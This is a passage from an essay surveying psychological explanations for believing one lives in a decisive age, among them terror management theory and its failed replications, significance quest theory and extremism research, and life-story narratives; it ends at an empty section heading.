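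A causal argument does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Albert Einstein argued after the war that only a world government could save civilisation from atomic weapons. There is still no world government, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity too cheap to meter, but electricity is still metered and billed. The Franck report is a famous example partly because its predictions came true. A researcher who wanted to learn how often such arguments identify real turning points would have to collect the failures too.

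No one has yet shown that 1945 was decisive in the sense that matters here. If a nuclear war destroys civilisation in 2100, any surviving historians will probably treat 1945 as the start of the events that led to it. If governments abolish nuclear weapons instead, 1945 will mark the start of a dangerous period that ended well.

### Forecasts and narrative judgements

The Franck committee made a forecast. They said what they expected to happen, roughly when and why, so others could question each step and later check the prediction against events. A narrative judgement places an event in a larger story, for instance as its beginning, turning point or climax. Someone in Prague in 1618 might have predicted that the emperor's army would fight the Bohemian rebels within three years, and the army's victory outside the city in November 1620 would have proved them right. If they had said only that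 the last act of history had begun, the battle could not have proved them right or wrong, because an act has no fixed length.

Restating a claim about the climax of history without the words that belong to stories is a simple way to tell whether it expresses a feeling or predicts something that evidence could test. In 1945, "this is humanity's final test" might have expressed only dread. It might also have meant that within ten years two hostile governments would be able to destroy each other's cities, which people could have argued about with evidence.

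The belief that one lives in a decisive age usually combines a near forecast with a very distant one. People can often check within a few years whether a weapon or a machine works as predicted. Nobody alive today can check whether its effects will last for thousands of years, so that part of the belief rests on an argument that later generations will be unable to undo them. This is easiest to argue for human extinction, which would leave nobody to undo it. It is much harder to argue for a government or a set of values, because its defenders would have to keep control through every later war, invention and change of mind.

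## Fear of death and the wish to outlast it

Someone who believes that the present will settle the long-run future also believes that what people do now will last. This belief may comfort people who fear death. The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that the fear of death lies behind most of what people do, and psychologists later built a theory on his argument and tested it in experiments.

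### Becker's hero systems

Becker began by observing that people know they will die. He thought nobody could bear to keep this knowledge constantly in mind, so people repress it with the help of their culture. He called a culture a hero system, because it gives people roles in which they can earn a feeling of lasting value. A soldier may earn it through courage, and parents by raising children who will have children of their own. People who play such a role well can feel that they belong to something death will not end.

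Becker used the word "hero" broadly. A clerk who spends thirty years paying for a house and leaves it to his daughters is a hero in this sense, though he probably wouldn't call himself one. Becker thought secular cultures worked the same way as religious ones, and that a skyscraper could do for its builders what a temple did for theirs.

Becker also thought modern hero systems were failing, because many young people no longer felt heroic in the roles society offered them. If he was right, this would help explain why ordinary sources of meaning fail some people, who might then look for a larger cause, such as deciding the future of the world. But his evidence came mostly from psychoanalysis, philosophy and anthropology, and it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong. If the clerk said he had bought the house because he liked living in it, Becker could reply that the clerk had repressed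 the real reason.

### Terror management theory

In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's argument into terror management theory, according to which cultural beliefs and self-esteem protect people from anxiety about death. A replication study, *Are we truly special and unique?*, describes the two defences. One is faith in a cultural worldview, which gives life order and promises safety, or some escape from death, to those who meet its standards. The other is self-esteem, the conviction that one meets those standards. A devout farmer needs both, because his belief that God rewards the good won't comfort him if he thinks he is wicked.

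A worldview can offer literal immortality, such as a soul that survives the body, or symbolic immortality through what people leave behind. Hart (2019) points out that symbolic immortality depends on other people, who must remember the dead person's contributions and share the values that made them worth remembering. He uses this to explain hostility between groups, because people with different values cast doubt on the standards by which others hope to be remembered.

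The theory implies that people who have just thought about death should defend their worldview more strongly. In the standard experiment, a randomly chosen half of the participants write about their feelings about their own death and what will happen to them as they die. Psychologists call this condition mortality salience. The other half write about something else, usually dental pain or watching television. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, because the theorists expect people to suppress thoughts of death at first and react only later. Finally, American participants might read one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it, and rate each author. A stronger preference for the author who praises the country counts as worldview defence.

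The argument from fear of death works only if writing about death brings death to mind and having death in mind makes people defend their worldview. Anyone who uses it to explain why people believe they live in a decisive age also has to show that the belief protects people from that fear.

### What fear of death predicts about the belief

If the theory is right, a reminder of death should make people surer of what they already believe. The bookkeeper of 1983, who organizes her week around preventing a nuclear war, should become more certain that the next few years are decisive, while her brother should become more certain that the scare is ordinary politics. There is no reason to think the reminder would persuade people like him that the times are decisive.

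Whether fear of death leads people to adopt the belief depends on how much protection the belief offers against that fear, which differs greatly among its three forms. In the fulfilment form, the believer contributes to a civilisation that will endure and may remember its founders. The catastrophe form offers no symbolic immortality if everyone dies, because nobody will be left to read the believer's books or inherit their house. In the fork form, someone who helps to save the world contributes to everything that follows, but only if the effort succeeds. Fear of death should therefore attract people most to the fulfilment form and put them off the catastrophe form, unless they expect an afterlife that does not depend on the world surviving.

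People who rely on symbolic immortality need the world to outlive them. This is almost the opposite of what Blumenberg's account suggests, since he described people who cannot bear the thought that it will.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that people may have a deep need for others to live on after them, which is what he means by "afterlife." He asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people would be badly shaken and lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher whose work might lead to a cancer treatment in fifty years, for example, would see little point in continuing it. Scheffler suspects that many activities without such a distant goal would also seem less worthwhile.

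Grief for the children and friends the asteroid would kill might explain this reaction, so Scheffler adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no new generation will replace the living. He expects people would feel much the same gloom, and concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival, since most people know they will die and still carry on quite happily. In a reply published with the lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that many things, including music and friendship, would keep their value even if humanity had no future.

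Scheffler's claim is about what people value. It could be true even if nobody feared death, so it does not depend on terror management theory. It also applies to people who have no hope of being remembered, as long as they care about something that only later generations can continue.

In Scheffler's example, nobody can stop the asteroid. If people could, helping to deflect it would be more worthwhile than almost any other activity. Someone who already accepts that extinction is a danger therefore has a strong motive to believe that people can prevent it, and so to prefer the fork to the catastrophe. Fear of death could be a much better explanation of why believers think they can save the world than of why they think it needs saving.

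An ordinary future would also provide symbolic immortality, with less risk. For example, a clerk can leave his house to his daughters whether or not he lived in a decisive age.

### Reactions to forecasts of extinction

If symbolic immortality requires survivors but an immortal soul does not, people who firmly believe in a soul should find it easier to accept that humanity will die out. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested this in five studies. In each, participants read an article predicting the end of humanity, and the researchers measured how much they resisted or agreed with it.

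In the first study, people who had reported a firm belief in a soul on a questionnaire weeks earlier resisted the extinction article less. They might have been readier to agree with any scientific article, so in the second study 81 people also read an unrelated one. Believers and nonbelievers accepted it about equally, but believers again accepted the extinction article more readily. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes the studies and gives the sizes of the later groups.

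Many people who believe in a soul also want to leave something behind on earth, so in the third study the researchers gave some of the 80 participants a questionnaire that prompted them to think about symbolic immortality before they read the article. Soul believers who had filled it in agreed with the article less than those who had not, a reversal of the earlier pattern. In the fourth study, with 144 people, the comparison groups thought about either their own death or severe dental pain. Soul believers agreed least after thinking about symbolic immortality. Thinking about leaving a legacy seems to have reduced their agreement in a way that merely thinking about death did not.

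The fifth study was meant to rule out concern for family and friends. Its 74 participants read that the end would come in 50 to 200 years, which Lifshin told Levesque was too late to kill even their expected grandchildren. The results were the same. But a 20-year-old reader would be only 70 at the early end of that range, and could easily have living children and grandchildren. Scheffler's infertile world separates the two concerns better, because nobody in it dies early.

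The pattern fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. The researchers could not randomly assign belief in the soul, and people who hold it often belong to religions that already teach that the world will end, so an article predicting the end may have sounded familiar to them. This would explain the results of the first two studies, but not the effect of the questionnaire in the others. The groups were also small for these comparisons. The third study divided 80 people by belief and by questionnaire, which left few in each group.

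Readers can also agree with an article about extinction without believing that their own generation will decide the outcome. As far as the published summary and Levesque's account describe them, none of the articles gave readers a part in preventing the end. A test of the fork form would need articles that do, and it would need to measure whether having that part made readers' lives feel more meaningful. Another experiment with doomsday articles measured whether the forecast alone had this effect.

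Fear of death gives people who do not believe in a soul a motive to reject forecasts of extinction. Those who accept such a forecast do so because the evidence or another motive outweighs that fear.

### Progress and longer lives

Secular people may find the fulfilment form more comforting. *Things Will Get Better* (Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2009) tested whether belief in human progress protects against the fear of death. Participants reminded of death disagreed more strongly with an essay that called progress an illusion. Reading such an essay also made death-related words come to mind more easily. The researchers concluded that people use faith in progress partly to keep the thought of death away.

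Faith in progress is a weaker claim than the belief that one lives in a decisive age. Someone can expect medicine and government to improve slowly for another thousand years without thinking that the present plays a special part. That person would have the comfort that Rutjens and colleagues describe without needing to believe they live at the climax of history.

The hope of living much longer differs from other hopes connected with death because it depends on timing. A treatment that stops ageing will do nothing for people who die the year before it arrives. Of these hopes, this one gives people the clearest reason to want a great change soon, even if they don't expect anyone to remember them. Some people now expect AI to make much longer lives possible, so this hope may help explain the wish to build AI faster.

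In *Mortality Salience, Religiosity, and Indefinite Life Extension* (2018), Lifshin and colleagues reported that reminders of death increased support for extending life indefinitely among less religious participants. Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) found that a reminder of death made atheists defend their worldview more, but that this effect was weaker when the researchers first presented indefinite life extension as medically possible. Presenting a supernatural afterlife as possible did not weaken the effect, presumably because atheists found little reassurance in it.

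People can want such a treatment without expecting it. A 60-year-old may support the research but think the treatment will come too late for her. These experiments, like those on progress, also depend on reminders of death having the effects that terror management theorists describe.

### Many Labs 4

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), the largest attempt to repeat the standard experiment, was designed to test whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help to design them. The team chose a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues because they expected it to replicate. 21 American labs tested 2,220 participants. About half the labs designed their own version without expert advice, and the rest followed a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped to prepare.

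Neither group of labs found that writing about death increased participants' preference for the pro-American author. Since there was no effect to compare, the project could not answer its original question. The final report, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), analysed 1,550 people from 17 labs after exclusions and again found no effect. The estimated difference between participants who wrote about death and those who did not was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Lakens (2022) points out that this interval rules out even an effect of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small.

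The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) report in *Many Labs 4*, a post about the project, that at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at that time. A bitter election may well affect how Americans respond to essays about America. But if an election can remove the effect, the effect is a poor explanation for a belief that people have held in many countries and centuries.

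In 2020, the psychologists Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski argued that the project's published plan had called for at least 40 participants in each condition at each lab, and that Klein and colleagues had included labs with fewer. When they analysed only the labs that met this standard, they found a significant effect in the direction the theory predicts.

In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues analysed the data in all 45 ways that the rules for excluding people and labs allowed. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With almost everyone included, the data were about ten times more probable if there was no effect than if every lab had the same positive effect. Forty-three of the analyses favoured no effect. The other two favoured an effect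 by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7, and each used less than half the data.

Hoogeveen and colleagues also repeated the critics' analyses. With 699 participants from the labs that had taken expert advice, the data slightly favoured no effect. When they kept only white participants born in the United States, and then only those who also identified strongly with the country, the data favoured an effect by factors of 1.06 and 1.29, which are too close to one to count as evidence either way. The last group contained 225 people, about a tenth of those the labs had tested. The critics' rules therefore leave too little data to tell whether the effect exists, so the result neither refutes nor supports the theory.

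Smaller replications mostly agree with Many Labs 4. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found no effect of death reminders on patriotism among 101 Norwegians or 784 Americans. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report more failed replications. Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023), in *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*, found no effect on that bias among 895 Japanese adults, but some researchers had already suggested that East Asians do not respond to reminders of death by defending their worldview. If so, we can infer little about Americans from the Japanese result, though it still counts against the idea that fear of death has made people everywhere cling to their culture.

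### The published studies as a whole

Terror management researchers can cite hundreds of successful experiments, far more than failed ones. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 643 to 825 studies, depending on the analysis, to assess how reliable this evidence is.

A long list of successes can be misleading. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments on an effect that does not exist. By the usual standard, about 50 will appear to show an effect by chance. If journals publish only those, readers will see 50 successes and no failures. Statisticians have developed several methods to correct for this, but each relies on assumptions about which results go unpublished.

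Chen and colleagues often got conflicting results from the different methods they used. They concluded that some of the studies probably reflect real effects, that these effects vary widely, and that many individual findings may be spurious. They advised future researchers to expect a correlation of only 0.18 between the reminder and the response, and to follow expert guidance strictly.

With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.18 corresponds to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. According to a hostile commentary, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, the review put the average study at around 28 people per group. A study of that size would detect such a difference only about one time in four, so if the effect is real, most honest attempts to find it should have failed. A literature full of successes is therefore suspicious even if the reviewers' estimate is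 right. In Many Labs 4, the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.17 standard deviations, less than half the difference the reviewers advise researchers to expect. Anyone who accepts their estimate has to explain why the effect was so much smaller in those 17 labs.

Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, took a harsher view of the same data. Their method, z-curve, measures how far published results lie above the threshold for statistical significance. Well-designed studies of a real effect would mostly produce results well above it, but the terror management results cluster just above it and drop off steeply after that. They concede that the data included only significant results, which may make the selection look worse than it was.

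The Replication Index commentary uses z-curve to estimate that about 11% of all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have produced a significant result. The uncertainty runs from 5% to 21%, and chance alone would produce 5%. The published findings could therefore all be false, although the studies do not show that they are. Fifteen results were too strong to be due to chance. These may be worth repeating, although errors or fraud could also have produced them.

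The remaining defense of the theory is that the effect is strong in some circumstances and absent in others. Chen and colleagues did find large differences between studies. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) reports that, on their estimates, the true effects in such studies should range from −1.05 to 1.77. Many effects would then be the opposite of what the theory predicts, yet no published study had reported one. Either researchers suppressed those results or the estimate of variation is wrong.

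An earlier review, *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), tested a specific version of this hope, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The 64 published results gave an average effect of 0.34. Correcting for missing results lowered the estimate to between −0.36 and 0.15, depending on the method.

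### Thoughts of death without the defence

Reminders of death seem to bring death to mind. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with 3,447 students at 22 labs in 11 countries, after publishing their plan. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Half then read a short news article about a renovated hotel, to create a delay, and the others went straight to one of two word tasks.

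In the more common task, participants filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could relate to death, such as "COFF_ _", which could be "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, or about one extra word for every six people. The effect was strongest when there was no delay.

The timing fits the theory poorly, because theorists expect people to push thoughts of death away at first and to have them return later. Rife and colleagues suggest the result may only be ordinary priming, in which thinking about any subject makes related words come to mind more easily for a while. A student who had written about a holiday, for example, might have found it easier to think of "beach".

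The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the data came from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when students writing about toothache may also have been thinking about death, which would have reduced the difference. *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?* (Leung, Chew and Caltabiano, 2024) found no significant effect in a similar word task, but it divided 203 people among four conditions, far too few to detect an effect of one extra word per six people.

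Rife and colleagues did not measure worldview defence. Their result is therefore compatible with Many Labs 4, since people can think of death more readily without becoming more patriotic. Rife and colleagues also suggest that a few minutes of writing may be too weak a reminder to trigger the defence. A parent's funeral or a frightening diagnosis might trigger it. In that case the theory could still be right, but the hundreds of writing experiments were never a good test of it.

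Only the first step from the fear of death to decisive-age belief has good support, and it is the least interesting. In the best large test, reminding people of death did not detectably make them defend their worldview. That undermines the experiments on progress and on life extension, which used the same kind of reminder. The first two studies by Lifshin and colleagues avoid this problem because they compared people with different beliefs without reminding them of death. These studies suggest that secular people resist forecasts of extinction, but they still need repeating with many more people.

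Becker could still be right, because fear of death might shape a whole life in ways that a half-hour experiment would not reveal. But people can want to leave something behind without being afraid of dying. A retired teacher may plant oaks she will never see full grown because she wants to feel that she made a difference to the village, and she might want that just as much if she expected to live for ever.

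## The need to matter

The retired teacher who plants oaks wants to make a difference to her village, and she probably also wants the village to think well of her for it. Living in a decisive age could satisfy both wishes, because anyone who helps settle the long-run future makes a very large difference, and people who know about it have good reason to be grateful.

### Significance quest theory

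The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues developed significance quest theory to explain how far people will go for respect, and first applied it to terrorism. *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) defines the need for significance as the need to have social worth. People satisfy it by living up to values they share with those whose opinion they care about. The values can be almost anything, so a soldier may earn significance through courage and a model through beauty. Kruglanski and colleagues think everyone has this need, though it is much stronger in some than in others.

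Becker thought that people want to be heroes in their culture because they fear death. Kruglanski and colleagues treat the fear of death as only one of many things that can make a person feel insignificant. They cite hundreds of terror management experiments in support of their theory, and that part of their case looks weak after Many Labs 4. But the theory does not depend on those experiments, because a man whose friends have humiliated him may badly want to restore his standing without thinking about death at all.

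People pursue significance only some of the time. The most familiar trigger is a loss, as when a factory worker loses his job or a student's friends drop her. An insult to a person's group can have the same effect. The threat of a loss may be enough. A young man might volunteer for a dangerous mission because he would be ashamed to stay behind. People can also pursue significance when nothing is wrong in their lives, because they see a chance to gain it. Kruglanski and colleagues stress this possibility because research on extremism had looked almost entirely at grievance and humiliation.

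Kruglanski and colleagues illustrate how good significance can feel with the case of Marwan Abu Abeida, a 20-year-old Iraqi fighter who volunteered to become a suicide bomber. He told a Time reporter in 2005 that the day he learned he was on the list was the happiest of his life. However, a man about to die for a cause has strong reasons to describe it that way.

The need to matter can become strong enough to override a person's other concerns. People usually have several needs that limit one another. A father who wants glory also wants to see his children grow up, and this normally keeps him at home. If his need for glory becomes overwhelming, his other needs no longer restrain him. Kruglanski and colleagues call this a motivational imbalance. Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, illustrate it with someone who needs money so badly that they stop caring about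 their safety and friends, and may rob a bank. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* uses the similar example of a hungry person who steals.

A motivational imbalance explains why people make extreme sacrifices for a cause, but not why they think the cause is real or urgent.

Psychologists explain the pursuit of significance with the 3N model, which combines need, narrative and network. Hungry people know to eat without being told, but people who need significance have to learn from others what would earn it. They learn it from a narrative, a shared story about which actions serve the group's values. A network of people who accept the narrative makes it believable and rewards those who live by it. In violent extremism, the narrative supplies a cause and justifies violence on its behalf, and the network makes that violence seem morally acceptable (Kruglanski, Jasko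 and colleagues, *The Making of Violent Extremists*, 2018).

The theory also covers humanitarian sacrifice. A nurse who leaves a comfortable job to work in an epidemic may have the same need as the bomber, but a different narrative and different friends. Kruglanski and colleagues add that this does not make the two acts morally equal.

### A decisive age as the narrative

Suppose the bookkeeper of 1983 had lost a promotion to a younger colleague that spring. According to the theory, the setback would make her want to matter. The disarmament group's account of the nuclear danger would give her a way to do so, and the other volunteers would respect her for giving up her Tuesday evenings.

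The belief that the next few years are decisive is an unusually good narrative for meeting the need to matter. Many achievements impress only a few people. Chess players may revere a grandmaster whose neighbours have never heard of him. Kruglanski and colleagues suggest that someone who discovers a cure for a disease may earn more significance than someone who cares for stray animals, because more people value the cure and they value it more highly. By the same reasoning, saving humanity should earn the most significance, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. The short deadline adds to the attraction. Kruglanski and colleagues note that people can find offers of quick significance very attractive, and someone who expects the next ten years to decide the fate of the world does not have to wait until the end of a long career to matter.

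But although nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, far fewer people think its survival is at stake now. The bookkeeper's brother cares about humanity too, but he thinks she is wasting her time on Tuesdays. Her belief earns her respect only from people who share it, and others may respect her less for it. If she wanted only social worth, she would probably do better coaching the local softball team.

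The need for significance should therefore strengthen whatever the people around someone already believe. Kruglanski and colleagues describe two experiments that fit this prediction. In one, Dutch adults whom researchers had prevented from reaching a goal became the most willing to volunteer to help refugees if their friends and family valued volunteering. In the other, Americans read that college-educated people generally either supported or opposed military intervention in Syria. Those whom the researchers had frustrated moved closer to whichever view they had read about.

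If belief in a decisive age works the same way, frustration will make people surer that the age is decisive when they are among believers, and surer that it is not when they are among sceptics. This could help explain how the belief stays strong in a group that already holds it, but not how the group came to hold it or why a lone believer keeps it when everyone nearby thinks it is silly.

### Evidence from extremists

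Nearly all the evidence for the theory comes from research on extremism. Researchers have occasionally applied the 3N model to other subjects, as in *The 3N Model and collective support for extreme measures to combat COVID-19*, but they have mostly studied whether people use or approve of violence, which is very different from what people believe about the long-run future.

*Quest for significance and violent extremism* (Jaśko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2017) examined 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Offenders were more likely to have used violence if they had suffered an economic loss of significance, such as failure at work, or a social one, such as rejection. Those with radicalised friends were also more likely to have been violent, but those with radicalised relatives were not. Since everyone in the study had already broken the law for an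 ideology, the results help to explain who turns to violence but do not show that a loss led anyone to adopt the ideology.

*Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 17 reports, separated the need for significance, which a loss creates, from the quest for significance, which is the motivation to act on that need. Violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest, moderately with narrative and network, and only weakly with the need.

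Wood and Hales covered a wider set of needs, including belonging and self-esteem, and collected 248 correlations from studies of 30,082 people. The average correlation between needs and extremism was 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But people whose needs were better satisfied were slightly less extreme (−0.09), while people who wanted more of something, such as respect or belonging, were more extreme (0.21). In an exploratory analysis, Wood and Hales found the same pattern for the need for a good reputation, which is the closest of these needs to the need for significance.

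Both meta-analyses suggest that wanting significance is more closely related to extremism than lacking it. A biographer should therefore be slow to explain someone's beliefs by their loneliness at school or the loss of a job at thirty. Even the correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Wood and Hales estimate that the true correlation in a new population could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.59.

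Most samples in Wood and Hales's analysis were of non-extremists, such as students, and only two of the 248 correlations involved actual behaviour. The correlations also don't show whether the need or the extremism came first.

*The significance quest theory and the 3N model* (Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 studies without averaging their results. It counts 74 whose findings supported the theory and 29 whose findings contradicted it. The counts add up to more than 84, presumably because a study can test several predictions and confirm only some of them.

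The contrary results came mainly from studies testing whether a loss of significance is linked to extremism or to acceptance of the narrative, or whether a network is linked to extremism. The doubtful link between loss and narrative matters most for decisive-age belief, because the narrative is the part of the theory that concerns what people believe. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model* reports more consistent evidence linking a loss of significance to belonging to a radical network, and the quest for significance to the narrative. People who have lost standing may therefore look for company first and adopt the group's beliefs later, if at all, which would be a selection effect rather than a bias in how they weighed the evidence.

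The search for significance may also need something else to turn it towards violence. Hameiri, Moore-Berg and Bruneau, in *The Search for Significance Leads to Political Violence*, point out that people could easily seek significance in more benign ways. In their preregistered study of 393 people, searching for significance predicted support for political violence only among those with a strong tendency to see themselves as victims in their dealings with others. If Hameiri and colleagues are right, some of the evidence for the theory is really evidence about grievance, and a person who wants to matter but holds no grudge might be more likely to choose a peaceful activity, such as volunteering.

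A much larger study also found that grievance was important. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, questioned 10,407 people in 40 countries to compare the twelve factors that an earlier meta-analysis had most strongly linked to willingness to use violence for a cause. When the researchers considered all twelve together, three remained consistently linked to that willingness: a readiness to find moral excuses for violence, an obsessive passion for the cause, and a sense that others discriminate against one's group. Which ideological group people supported explained little beyond these three factors.

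The twelve factors did not include the need for significance itself. Bélanger and colleagues suggest that obsessive passion corresponds to it, but people can also become obsessed with a cause because they are convinced it is urgent. A doctor who thinks of nothing but an epidemic is not necessarily trying to prove her worth.

The theory's breadth makes this problem worse. Kruglanski and colleagues regard competence, independence and belonging as ways of being significant. When participants in one experiment failed at a task and then described themselves as more connected to other people, the researchers counted this as a search for significance. They could probably have said the same if the participants had become more ambitious. Because the theory can explain so many reactions, any one of them gives it only limited support.

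### Evidence from peaceful activists

Kruglanski and colleagues also describe six studies of labour, feminist and environmental activists, whose case is closer to the bookkeeper's. Activists who thought their cause more important were more willing to take peaceful action for it, partly because doing so made them feel more significant. On this account, someone who believes that a cause will decide the whole future should feel especially significant when working for it.

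One of the studies compared two groups of Polish environmentalists who wanted to stop the government from logging a forest. Those who camped there and chained themselves to the logging machines reported more pride and a stronger sense of meaning than those who joined demonstrations or gave money. Their sacrifices may have caused these feelings, or people with stronger feelings may have been more willing to make sacrifices. Either way, the feelings are not evidence that they exaggerated the danger to the trees, since the government's machines were already in the forest.

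To find out whether the need to matter supports a belief, researchers could satisfy the need in some other way and see whether the belief weakens. Kruglanski and colleagues draw on a large body of research in which people affirm an important personal value, for example by writing about it, before or after they encounter information that threatens their self-image. They typically become less defensive and more open-minded about it. A researcher could ask people who believe they live in a decisive age to affirm a value in this way, then show them a good argument that they do not. If they took the argument more seriously than believers who had not affirmed a value, the need to matter, or at least a need to think well of themselves, had probably been protecting the belief. If the affirmation made no difference, they may simply have thought the evidence was on their side.

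### Mattering to people and mattering in the universe

Social worth is only one kind of mattering. Costin and Vignoles measured another, whether people feel their lives matter in the larger scheme of things, and found that it predicted how meaningful people later judged their lives to be. One of their statements was "Given the vastness of the universe, my life does not matter". A hermit who prays for the world might disagree with it even though nobody admires him, while a popular barman might agree.

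Before their two studies that followed people over time, Costin and Vignoles tested their questions on 314 social media users. They found that this sense of mattering overlapped with self-esteem and belonging but was distinct from both. Mattering and purpose were about equally strongly related to judgements of meaning, even when the researchers accounted for mood. The case that mattering is more important than purpose therefore rests on the later studies.

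In one of those later studies, Costin and Vignoles questioned the students a third time, but the answers had barely changed since the second. The students' earlier judgements of meaning accounted for 82.5% of the variation in the new ones, leaving very little for mattering or anything else to predict. Costin and Vignoles suspect that some students remembered their previous answers. If people's sense of meaning really is that stable, a new belief about history might change it less than a recent convert would expect.

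Someone who holds the fork form of decisive-age belief can feel that they matter in the universe without anyone else's agreement, as long as they think they can affect the outcome, but they need other believers to gain social worth from the belief. The need for ordinary human contact may be a large part of what draws people in, since mattering to other people contributes to meaning at least as much as mattering in the universe does, according to *Interpersonal mattering and the experience of meaning in life*.

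In *From relatedness frustrated to violent extremism*, Waterschoot and Roets (2025) surveyed people about extremist attitudes. They also asked whether participants felt independent, competent and close to other people, and treated a lack of these as a loss of significance. The main risk factor was a lack of closeness, which they measured with statements such as "I feel the relationships I have are just superficial". Feeling incompetent or controlled by others added relatively little. A lonely person who joins a movement to save the world may therefore be getting more from the other members than from the prospect of saving it. That person might have been just as content in a group that gave them no reason to think the age was decisive, such as a choir.

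### One person's share of history

It is hard to matter to the world as a whole because so many other people live in it. The philosopher Guy Kahane argued in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014) that something's significance depends on how much difference it makes to the value of the whole, compared with everything else of value there. A doctor who saves ten lives in a village of fifty people is extremely important to the village, but much less important to a country whose doctors save thousands of lives a week, even though she has done the same amount of good. Kahane points out that humanity could be immensely significant despite its tiny size if there is no other intelligent life in the universe.

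If importance is comparative, living in a decisive age makes each person more important by giving them a larger share of the influence over the future. Suppose history consists of 100 equally influential centuries, and a billion people share each century's influence equally. Each person then has 1 part in 100 billion of all the influence anyone will ever have. If the present century instead held half of all influence, each person living in it would have 1 part in 2 billion, which is 50 times as much.

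That is still almost nothing. But suppose also that 1,000 people hold a tenth of the century's influence. Each of them would then have 1/20,000 of all influence, which is 100,000 times as much as if everyone shared the century's influence equally. The table shows one person's share of all influence in each case, including that of a member of such a group in an ordinary century.

| | Equal share among a billion people | One of 1,000 people who hold a tenth |
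|---|---|---|
| Century with a hundredth of all influence | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Century with half of all influence | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

With these numbers, belonging to the powerful group adds far more to a person's importance than living in the decisive century. A member of that group in an ordinary century has 2,000 times the influence of someone with an equal share in the decisive one. People who want to be important should therefore find it much more attractive to believe that they belong to a small group that will decide the future than to believe only that the future will be decided soon.

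It is easier to find out whether one belongs to an influential group than whether one lives in an influential century. A presidential adviser can usually tell whether the president follows her advice, but she will not live to see whether her century held half of all influence. Wishful thinking about the century is therefore harder to correct. It is also most rewarding for people who already have some power, because they need only overestimate the importance of their own time to count themselves among the most important people who have ever lived. Heads of government in a nuclear crisis could feel this temptation, and perhaps people at the leading AI companies could too.

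People probably care less about such shares than the arithmetic implies. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 2 billion, and people don't usually compare themselves with everyone who will ever live. The mayor of a small town is one of the few people who decide its future. If she cares mainly about the respect of its residents, as significance quest theory suggests, she may feel important enough.

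Wanting to be important is also different from wanting things to go well, and the difference shows when someone else solves the problem. In December 1987, the American and Soviet leaders signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, including those whose deployment had alarmed the bookkeeper in 1983. If she had wanted only to keep her son safe, she would have been relieved, whoever deserved the credit. If she had also wanted to be one of the people who prevented the war, she might have felt a little disappointed that the two governments had managed it without her. But she might also have been sad just because she would miss her friends on Tuesday evenings.

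## Seeing one's life as a hero's story

If the treaty of 1987 disappointed the bookkeeper, she may have seen her life as a story in which she helped save the world, and the two governments had taken over her part. Many psychologists believe that people make sense of their lives through stories. If so, liking a certain kind of plot might affect what people believe about their own time.

### Life stories

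The psychologist Dan McAdams argues that people's identity is largely a story they tell about themselves. They select events from their past, imagine a future, and connect the two in a plot with characters and themes. They also borrow their culture's shared plots, which psychologists call master narratives. A soldier may come to terms with a terrible year by treating it as part of a story about patriotism. A scientist whose work other researchers keep rejecting may see the rejections as episodes in a search for truth.

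In McAdams's two- to three-hour interviews, people describe their lives as if they were books with chapters. Adults strongly committed to helping later generations tend to describe bad events that led to growth, while depressed people more often describe lives that have stalled or got worse. In *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (2023), Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, including McAdams, point out that such findings don't show whether the story or the sense of meaning comes first, since people whose lives feel meaningful may simply have better stories to tell. They therefore tested whether telling one's life as a hero's journey makes it feel more meaningful.

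### The seven elements

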